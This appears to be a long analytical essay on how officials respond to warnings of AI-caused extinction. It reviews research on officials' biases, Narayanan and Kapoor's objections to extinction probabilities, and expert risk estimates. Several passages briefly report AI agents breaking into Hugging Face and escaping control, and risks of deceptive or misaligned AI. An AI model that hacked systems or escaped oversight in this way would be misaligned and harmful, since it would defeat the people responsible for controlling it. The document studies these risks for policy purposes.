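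A disaster can change what voters want, at least for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, with 64% in favour. In New Orleans itself, 30% of residents named flood defences as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters named them as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain the whole drop.

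In this case, voters seem to be relying on the availability heuristic, judging the danger by what they can remember. Incentives and bias can therefore both explain a decision, because a clear-headed politician may be responding to biased voters.

### Short tenures, visible costs and blame

Short terms in office weaken the incentive further. A law that halved a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would, in 99 cases out of 100, make no difference to what happened during a minister's two years in office. But companies would complain at once, and some might move abroad. Opponents could blame the minister for any lost jobs, and nobody could show that the law had saved lives.

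Fear of blame gives officials some motive to prevent disasters, because American voters punish leaders for them. Healy and Malhotra (2010), in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, found that the president's party lost votes after tornado damage. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters also punished presidents and governors for severe weather, but responded much more strongly to what those leaders did about it. A politician can therefore keep voters' support after a hurricane by handling the aftermath well. Extinction would leave no aftermath to handle and no voters, so fear of blame gives officials a reason to prevent AI disasters that people would survive, but no extra reason to prevent one that kills everyone.

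Incentives can also favour action, because voters can reward visible measures such as airport security. A politician might ignore an extinction warning while voters are uninterested, then rush through an emergency law once they are frightened. An observer could mistake the first response for a failure of imagination and the second for probability neglect, even though the politician's estimate of the risk never changed.

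### Three routes to a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, to whom Tokson was replying, made the argument from thin evidence in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept. If the restriction rests on a probability, the government must be able to explain where the probability came from. They consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction from AI and think each fails.

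One way to estimate a risk is to count how often similar events have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and the choice might change the insurer's estimate by perhaps 20%. Choosing one is harder for political events. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with other countries' exits from international agreements. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these classes shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. The same objection applies to Tokson's appeal to the species that humans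 have wiped out.

Another way to estimate the probability is to model how the event would come about. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Extinction from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a reliable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor object that even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

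That leaves the judgment of forecasters, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long tournament in 2022, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed professional forecaster gave estimates of AI extinction risk that differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are little help in settling such disagreements, because a good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities.

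In the proof, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events are almost the same. Let e be the lowest figure the second forecaster will give, here 0.01. On the logarithmic score, which is based on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the average gap between them is about e². Chance hides a gap that small unless there are roughly 1/e⁴ forecasts to compare, which is 100 million. On the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the gap is about e³ and the number needed is about 1/e⁶, or a trillion, which is more forecasts than anyone will ever make.

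The proof is much stronger against an estimate of 1% than against one of 10%. If the second forecaster never went below 10%, the same formula gives about 10,000 forecasts on the logarithmic score, which a large group of forecasters could produce. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that success at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to go too low, but set these aside because they think the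 burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That rule is defensible for deciding when a government may limit freedom, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that officials add a further distortion. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their view, experts had expressed vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers were then treating as vague feelings again.

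If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an official who sets an extinction estimate aside is reasoning well. They still want governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two know that restrictions would raise it. The reader also thought officials should ask whether a policy would still be adequate if the risk turned out to be high.

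### How far Narayanan and Kapoor have moved

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species, and argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic government action. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

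By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were saying more in *AI as Normal Technology* about when precaution is justified. They accepted that governments may sometimes restrict a technology before it has done harm, but wanted stronger reasons for doing so, especially if a less restrictive policy would work. They preferred resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They attributed governments' neglect of resilience to incentives and institutions, arguing that the US government is slow to act and finds restrictions on a few AI companies easier to justify than changes to society at large.

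Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds most explicitly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. They were not certain that AI would give attackers the advantage over defenders, but thought the evidence strong enough to warrant urgent action. However, they also saw the incidents as support for their expectation that dangerous behaviour would become visible before it did serious harm.

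They now give more weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds unless something like this causes a sudden break with past progress. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will test, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research.

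They have therefore changed their views on how careless companies are, how fast some dangers are growing and how urgently governments should respond. Their views on method have changed much less. They still want officials to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defend against each, and they don't treat escaped AI agents as a step towards inevitable catastrophe. People who had been following the evidence would behave in roughly this way, whether or not their starting point was right.

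### Replies to the argument from thin evidence

Having no estimate is different from having an estimate of zero. An official who rejects every published probability still has to accept or refuse each policy, and that choice implies a judgment about the odds. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a fully effective precaution costs $50 billion, refusing the precaution makes sense on expected loss only when the probability is below 0.5%. An official who refuses it because the experts' figures are unreliable has in effect assumed a probability below 0.5% without defending it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related objection to the 2025 essay, rejecting the idea that officials can label some risks "speculative" and give them lower priority.

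Governments also act on soft judgments in other areas, as Tokson pointed out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call for urgent action on cyberattacks without giving a probability. They can reply that AI agents have already broken into computer systems, whereas no AI has come close to killing everyone. They can also say that a more burdensome policy needs a stronger justification. That seems right, but it counts against a permanent ban far more than against compulsory testing, so it doesn't justify officials doing nothing.

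Some people distrust the warnings because of who gives them. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. An official has good reason to discount what an interested party says. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, perhaps to make the company's products sound powerful, the warning should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspect that the executives' motives are selfish, but think dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

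Distrust of executives is also a weak reason to ignore warnings from former employees. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Coxon said "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone who gives up a job to attack two AI companies is unlikely to be advertising their products. Franzen and Sinha both remain sceptical of the warning, reasonably, because a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Coxon had also spent years among people who worry about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of selection inflates estimates.

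Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, rejects the idea that charlatans invented the prospect of imminent superintelligence, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records limits how much an official can infer from these people's views, but the views still give the official a reason to examine the arguments instead of the speakers' motives.

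### What would tell the explanations apart

Bias, incentives and sound judgment can all lead an official to ignore a warning one year and act on it the next. These explanations differ in what would cause the change. The table gives the response each one predicts when one factor changes and the rest stay the same.

| What changes | If bias explains officials | If incentives do | If sound judgment does |
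|---|---|---|---|
| A warning becomes more vivid | Concern rises sharply | Nothing, unless voters or rivals react | Nothing |
| Voters or rivals start to care | Little, beyond the effect of hearing more about the danger | Officials act | Little |
| Strong new evidence appears, but few people notice | Little | Little | Officials adjust in proportion |
| Years pass without a disaster | Concern fades | Concern fades if voters lose interest | Concern falls slightly |

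The Hugging Face break-in was a gripping story, it worried voters, and it was evidence about what AI agents do when companies control them badly. An official who became more concerned afterwards could have been responding to any of these. Coxon's resignation is a slightly better test of what officials respond to, because it was dramatic but added little technical evidence. If they responded more to the resignation than to a detailed technical account of the break-in, bias or incentives would be the more likely explanation. Sinha names both events as triggers for a month in which safety dominated debate about AI, and thinks something similar has happened at least once a year since 2023.

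Private decisions help to separate bias from incentives. A minister who reacts strongly to a frightening briefing voters will never hear about is probably not seeking votes. Legislators about to retire have less reason to please voters, so if they treat warnings the same way as colleagues who face a close election, electoral incentives probably matter less than the theory suggests. Officials' responses to rival countries are harder to interpret. An official who supports a pause only after China agrees to one may be copying a competitor, or may have sensibly concluded that a joint pause would reduce the risk more than a pause by one country.

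A failure to respond to evidence can also have causes other than bias. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular technology podcast made about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, such as whether people could recover from a failure, and seldom about present facts. A careful official who already accepts that AI is improving quickly, but expects people to correct its failures in time, might therefore not change their mind after a new report on what AI can do today. The fair test of bias is whether officials respond to evidence about the point on which they disagree with the people warning them.

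The explanations also make different predictions about permanent civil servants, who don't stand for election. If electoral incentives are the cause, civil servants' private assessments should follow the evidence more closely than ministers' public decisions do. If the cause is a general human bias, civil servants should show it too.

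## Tests of these biases on politicians and civil servants

Politicians and civil servants show several of the biases that psychologists found in students and the public, which makes it harder to argue that selection and experience protect officials from them. The evidence is strong for framing and overconfidence and moderate for insensitivity to how much good a policy does, but thin for probability neglect and availability, the two errors that matter most for extinction warnings.

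### Whether officials respond to the odds

The closest thing to a test of probability neglect in officials is *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). It asked 208 students at the US National War College to judge three imaginary operations: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Most were military officers around the rank of colonel, and others were civilians from intelligence agencies and the State Department. In the rescue, ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular Syrian compound at 50%, 65% or 80%, depending on the version. If the raid failed, ISIS would almost certainly kill them. Participants generally opposed operations with poor odds and supported those with good ones.

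Officials who neglected probability completely would have answered much the same way at all three levels. But Sunstein's theory is mainly about frightening outcomes that are very unlikely, and an officer who can tell 50% from 80% may still treat one in a hundred like one in a million. The researchers also didn't test a less emotional decision with the same odds, so they can't rule out that emotion weakened the officials' response to probability without removing it.

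The researchers mainly wanted to know whether officials react differently to numbers and words. Some people read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and others read that the chance was 65%. In this middle version, special forces had an 80% chance of getting the hostages out alive if they were there, so the overall chance of a rescue was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The researchers also gave this version to 199 students at Air University, another American military college. On a seven-point scale, support for the raid averaged 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read numbers. Those who read numbers were also about a point more willing to wait for more information. War College students reacted similarly to this version, but across all three operations numbers made no clear difference to their support.

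Numbers may have made people more careful, or the two versions may have described different risks. Harm to civilians was "unlikely" in one version and had a 35% chance in the other. Friedman and colleagues cite a review which found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. People who read the numbers were therefore considering a raid that sounded roughly twice as dangerous to civilians.

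The same problem affects extinction warnings that give no figure. If one minister takes "risk of extinction" to mean one in ten and another one in a million, they will respond very differently even if both pay close attention to probability. Adding a figure might reduce this confusion, but it is hard to predict which policy it would favour. In the experiment, the risky action was sending in soldiers. With AI, some officials would see continued development as the risky action, while others would see a ban as the risky one.

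Numbers had a drawback when officials had to make the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the War College students judged 35 statements about world affairs. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from seven phrases, and their accuracy scores were 14% worse. The weakest forecasters caused most of this gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half. A minister who demands a percentage from advisers may therefore get a clearer but overconfident answer, especially from the weakest forecasters.

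### How much the size of a benefit matters

Officials also need to respond to how much good a policy would do. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether they do in a study of 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, many of them senior, whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Participants read about six imaginary programmes and chose the highest cost at which each was worth funding, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. The descriptions varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved the final goal or only a step towards it. The most effective version of a programme did 1,000 times as much good as the least effective.

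Toma and Bell measured the response as an elasticity, e. If a programme's impact is multiplied by k, its valuation is multiplied by k^e. An official with an elasticity of 1 would pay 1,000 times as much for 1,000 times the impact. The table shows what the measured elasticities imply.

| Who answered, and with what help | Elasticity | Increase in valuation for 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
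| American public, no help | 0.21 | About 4 times |
| Federal staff, no help | 0.33 | About 10 times |
| Federal staff, shown the cost per person helped | 0.53 | About 39 times |
| Federal staff, shown two versions side by side | 0.59 | About 59 times |

The staff did a little better than the public, but the difference could be due to chance. The most sensitive quarter of staff raised their valuations roughly in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter hardly changed theirs.

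An official might have good reasons for responding less than proportionately to a programme's impact. Budgets are limited, and a politician may get credit for launching a new programme whether it helps a thousand people or a million. But if staff's answers had reflected only what they wanted, the calculator that displayed the cost per person should have made no difference, since they could have worked the figure out from the description. Toma and Bell think many staff found it hard to turn facts about a programme into a sum of money. Staff were more sensitive to impact when they felt surer of their answers or were judging programmes in their own field, but not when they spent longer on the questions.

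This is close to the scope neglect that researchers found when they asked the public about birds and drinking water. Reaching ten times as many people raised the staff's valuations by only about 70%. Suppose the overall elasticity of 0.33 applied to a law that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. The law would save 10,000 times as many expected lives if that chance were 1% as if it were one in a million, but an official would value it only about 21 times as highly. This extrapolates well beyond the range Toma and Bell tested, but it suggests officials could miss most of the difference between a minor hazard and an enormous one.

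Part of the experiment also bears on probability. Some programmes achieved only an intermediate result, such as clicks on an advertisement for a health group, and the description said that one in 100 of the people who clicked would go on to join. Anyone who ignored this figure would have thought the programme 100 times better than it was. The staff's valuations responded to this feature about as weakly as to the number of people reached. Health advertisements aren't frightening, so officials can fail to take full account of a small probability even when they aren't afraid. A weak response to the stated chance of an AI catastrophe would not, by itself, show that fear was the cause.

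The side-by-side comparison worked best when the difference was large. Staff could easily tell which of two versions was better, but were less good at judging how much better. Both aids worked mainly by lowering the staff's valuations of the least effective programmes, which had been too high. Valuations of the best programmes stayed about the same. If officials treat hazards the same way, comparing extinction with smaller dangers might lead them to spend less on the smaller ones before it led them to spend more on AI. The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety made such a comparison, but without figures.

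Staff who had used an aid were no more sensitive when they went back to judging programmes without it, so a government that wanted the benefit would have to build such comparisons into its briefings. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real budgets. Only 13% of those invited completed the survey, and they gave quick individual judgments, whereas agencies may discuss a programme for months.

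### Confidence and accuracy

Officials may understand the odds they are given but be far too sure of their own opinions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of this, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending military colleges in the United States, Canada, Norway and Italy between 2015 and 2023, and about a quarter were civilians. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

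Only 57% of the statements that these officials gave a 90% chance of being true were in fact true. The table compares the officials with members of the public who took one of the same surveys online, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament with different questions.

| Stated chance | True for officials | True for the online public | True for tournament volunteers |
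|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Even when officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their answers were better than random, and they could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they were so overconfident that 68% of them would have scored better by giving every statement a 50% chance of being true. The pattern was the same for men and women, soldiers and civilians, and facts and forecasts.

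Overconfidence could make one official sure that extinction from AI is impossible and another sure that it is coming. This gives colleagues a reason to discount the certainty of both officials, but not to favour either view.

Friedman advises officials to treat something they think unlikely as having a chance closer to 40% than to 10%. That is sensible for surveys like these, in which 32% of the statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true. It would be a strange rule for extinction, because nobody has comparable extinction forecasts showing that low estimates are usually too low, and an official who applied the rule to every imaginable disaster would expect several to happen.

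A short warning made officials' estimates more accurate. Friedman gave some officials, chosen at random, about two minutes of reading that showed how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score, on which lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it. The students whom Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about their bias in judging causes of death had not improved. Friedman's officials may have done better because they could simply be less certain of everything, which accounted for nearly all of their improvement. They still scored worse on average than someone who always answered 50%, which earns 0.250. Each official took the survey only once, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

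The surveys measured first impressions. Friedman cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made at work, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Review by colleagues, or fear of embarrassment, may have overcorrected the analysts' instincts. A written assessment from civil servants could therefore be more cautious than their private opinions. Senior politicians may benefit less from these pressures. Friedman points out that leading members of the Bush administration assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq, and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading.

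### A hint of the availability heuristic

Friedman's surveys also contain the best existing evidence on availability bias in officials, though it is indirect. For 280 questions, he wrote two opposite versions and gave each official one of them at random. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. This means officials tended to slightly overestimate the chance that whichever statement they read was true.

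Friedman suggests that the availability heuristic may explain this. It is easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, so reasons for believing it come to mind more readily. The idea resembles Tversky and Kahneman's speculation about how people judge unprecedented events. Another explanation Friedman mentions is that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever the researcher puts to them. He did not vary how easily officials could think of examples, so his results can't separate the two explanations.

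Either explanation would matter for AI. If some officials were asked for the chance that AI causes extinction and others for the chance that humanity survives, the first group's answers might imply a higher risk of extinction than the second's. An average excess of ten points, split between the two answers, would matter little for an event with a 50% chance. With a similar excess for an event with a 1% chance, the wording of the question would influence the answer more than the evidence did. The surveys can't show whether the effect is that large for very small probabilities.

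The finding fits poorly with the view that officials discount disasters nobody has lived through. It suggests that describing an event in a question makes it seem more likely, at least while the official is thinking about it. Wiener and Posner could reply that officials are seldom asked about such disasters. Ministers would then neglect them because few warnings reach ministers, and might give too much weight to a warning that did.

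### Framing and the pull of existing views

Researchers have tested officials most directly on framing, in which different descriptions of the same choice lead to different decisions. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, using a version of a well-known problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In the problem, a new disease will infect 12,000 people, and there are two possible treatments. Some staff read that the first would save 4,000 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Other staff read that 8,000 people would die under the first treatment, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, but far more people choose the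 gamble when they read about deaths.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave a version of this problem to 154 serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. The table shows how many people in each group chose the gamble.

| Group | Description of lives saved | Description of deaths |
|---|---|---|
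| Original experiment | 28% | 78% |
| World Bank and British development staff | 22% | 65% |
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens of the same three countries | 36% | 71% |

Professional experience seems to offer little protection against the effect of wording. The politicians were about as sensitive to it as the citizens, and the development staff, who advise on real epidemics, were nearly as sensitive as the original participants. The development survey had one flaw, which was that its description of lives saved did not state that everybody else would die. Banuri and colleagues point out that this should have made the gamble look better in that version and so reduced the difference between the two versions, but the difference was still large.

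These framing experiments show that wording influences officials, but they don't show whether describing AI regulation as a certain economic loss, and its absence as an uncertain loss of life, would make officials more or less willing to gamble on extinction. The experiments use probabilities of one in three and two in three. When a loss is very unlikely, people's tendency to overweight small probabilities can make them accept a certain loss to avoid the gamble.

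From other tests, Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more inclined than citizens to continue a failing policy and to keep whatever arrangement is presented as the existing one. Their conclusion is stronger than the figures in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* justify. In one scenario, a $500 million loan scheme had returned less than promised, and its managers wanted another $100 million, which they said would recover the shortfall. Among the politicians, 84% agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. If the politicians agreed because of the money already lost, a bigger loss should have increased support, but support was slightly lower when the scheme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million. They may instead have liked the scheme or trusted the forecast.

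Similar shares of politicians (67%) and citizens (64%) preferred existing policy, and chance could easily explain the gap. Where governments have few rules on AI development, this preference could still lead some officials to resist new ones because they are new. An observer could mistake their resistance for a belief that extinction is unlikely.

Sheffer and colleagues also asked politicians to choose between a $10 million community centre in six months and a more expensive one in two years. On average, politicians would wait if the later budget was at least $14.3 million, and citizens if it was at least $14.6 million. Reminding politicians of an election raised their minimum from $14.0 million to $14.65 million, but the difference could be due to chance. In the loan scenario, adding an election a month away and questions from reporters also had little effect. This is weak evidence against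 the view that electoral incentives drive officials, because politicians can't lose their seats in a hypothetical election. The samples also didn't reflect the balance of parties. Canada's Conservatives held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but supplied only a third of the Canadian politicians in the first round and fewer in the second.

Existing opinions can also distort how officials read evidence. Banuri and colleagues showed development staff a table of results with these numbers:

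| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Took the action | 223 | 75 |
| Did not | 107 | 21 |

Reading the table correctly means comparing success rates rather than the number of good outcomes, which is highest in the top row. Outcomes were good in 223 of 298 cases (75%) with the action and in 107 of 128 (84%) without it. When the table described a skin cream, 65% of staff read it correctly. When it described the effect of a minimum wage on the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Staff who strongly favoured equality were more likely to misread the table when the numbers counted against a minimum wage, and staff who accepted inequality were more likely to misread it when the numbers supported one. An official with firm views on regulation or technology companies could misread a table of AI test results in the same way, which would affect policy even if the official judged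 probabilities correctly.

Discussion may correct some of these mistakes. In a follow-up, 81 economists at the British department answered alone in the morning, and most of them answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, though practice may account for some of that. A World Bank brief reports that talking to a partner also eliminated the tendency to keep spending on a failing project because of money already spent. Discussion made no difference to framing. Banuri and colleagues suggest that a partner can point out an arithmetical mistake, but that no one can show which answer is correct when the choice depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. A minister's decision on whether to ban a technology that might end humanity depends at least partly on that willingness.

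### Putting an extinction warning to the test

Interviews give more direct evidence of how officials view catastrophic risk, but they can't isolate the cause of an official's opinion. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2022), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams interviewed people who work on the governance of new technologies, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and scepticism was one of the main themes. A civil servant might be sceptical because they can't imagine a catastrophe, see no career in preventing one, or have examined the arguments and found them weak, and these reasons could be hard to tell apart in an interview. The interviewees also dealt with such risks professionally, so other officials may have thought about them even less.

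None of the experiments on officials described here covered extinction from AI. A suitable experiment would adapt the arsenic study that Sunstein ran on law students. Each official would read a short briefing on AI and on a law that would halve the chance of extinction over the next twenty years. Four groups would be given different figures for that chance: one in a million, one in 10,000, one in 100 or one in ten. A fifth group would get no figure. Half of each group would read a single plain sentence about extinction, and the other half would read a detailed account of how people would die. All the officials would then state the most they thought the government should spend on the law.

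Researchers could interpret the answers without knowing the true probability. If probability neglect explains officials' answers, the sums should rise with the stated chance under the plain wording but hardly rise under the vivid one. If officials instead give small probabilities too much weight, the sums should rise under both. Because Toma and Bell found weak responses to probability even when nothing frightening was at stake, the experiment would also need a hazard that isn't frightening, with the same odds and financial cost. Otherwise researchers might mistake difficulty with arithmetic for an effect of fear.

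Availability needs a different test, because news of an AI accident also gives officials evidence about the risk. Researchers could ask some of the officials who received no figure to list two ways in which AI might cause extinction, and ask others to list ten. Because listing ten is much harder, officials who rely on availability should rate extinction as less likely after trying to list ten than after listing two, even though they would have thought of more ways it could happen. Researchers could test for electoral incentives by telling some legislators that their answers would be published under their names and promising the rest anonymity.

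Each official should see only one probability at first, because comparing two would make people more sensitive to the difference. Later questions could use the method of *What policymakers want* (2026), an experiment that showed policymakers pairs of programmes with randomly varied evidence and costs. The policymakers chose which programme, if any, to recommend for a pilot or for full use. A version about AI could pair safety laws that differ in cost and in how much they reduce the risk.

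The practical obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Testing five levels of probability, each with two wordings, would require ten groups. A sample the size of Toma and Bell's would put only 19 people in each group, about as few as in the Harvard version of the arsenic experiment. A sample the size of Friedman's would put 189 in each, but he needed nineteen sessions over eight years to collect his, and it consisted mostly of soldiers, not legislators.

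Officials would also have to believe the figures. Toma and Bell told staff to assume that each programme would work exactly as described, which is easy to accept for a health campaign. An official who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts would regard every stated chance of extinction as a guess and might reasonably give the same answer to all of them. This would look like probability neglect in the results, so the researchers would have to ask officials afterwards what they thought the probability was and how worried they had felt while deciding.

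## How likely experts say the catastrophe is, and how governments record it

Whether a strong response to an extinction warning looks like probability neglect depends partly on how likely extinction is. In 2025 and 2026, experts gave officials several probability estimates covering different events and periods.

The House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate gave no probability of losing control of AI, although it reported that experts agreed existing systems could not yet undermine human control. In March, a technology minister told Parliament that the British government was preparing for risks that included "the possibility of very rapid progress", but did not say how likely that was (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

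The most systematic estimates came in June. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and each expert rated only the kinds they knew about. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

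The experts estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons. Assuming precautions were taken, that estimate fell to 12%, and the one for misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%, but no risk fell below 5%.

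The threshold for a catastrophe in this study is far below extinction. An event qualifies if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the minimum death toll, and a financial disaster could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year.

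A minister who took 21.5% for the chance of extinction would therefore be badly mistaken. It would also be a mistake to add up the risks, because they overlap. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, could count under two headings. If 18 independent events each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that their results do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe.

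The averages may also be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and some had put themselves forward. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, and an average hides that disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel said 5% and the rest said 80%, the average would be 20%, though no panelist gave an estimate near that.

### Figures for extinction itself

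In September 2026 officials heard much blunter estimates. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance at "&gt;10% within the next decade". Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable", according to a Business Insider report cited in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

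Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. Hubinger offered his as a personal opinion, and Hinton called an estimate reasonable, which does not necessarily mean he shares it. VandeHei and Allen considered the warnings from Anthropic's staff "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought members of Congress should know about them. Officials have some reason to listen to staff at AI companies, who see models before the public does, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about selection applies to these staff too.

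Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. Saeri and colleagues also note that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate general forecasters do.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
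|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, highest of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm | To 2030 | 21.5% |
| Earlier forecasting tournaments | A catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
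| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Next decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |

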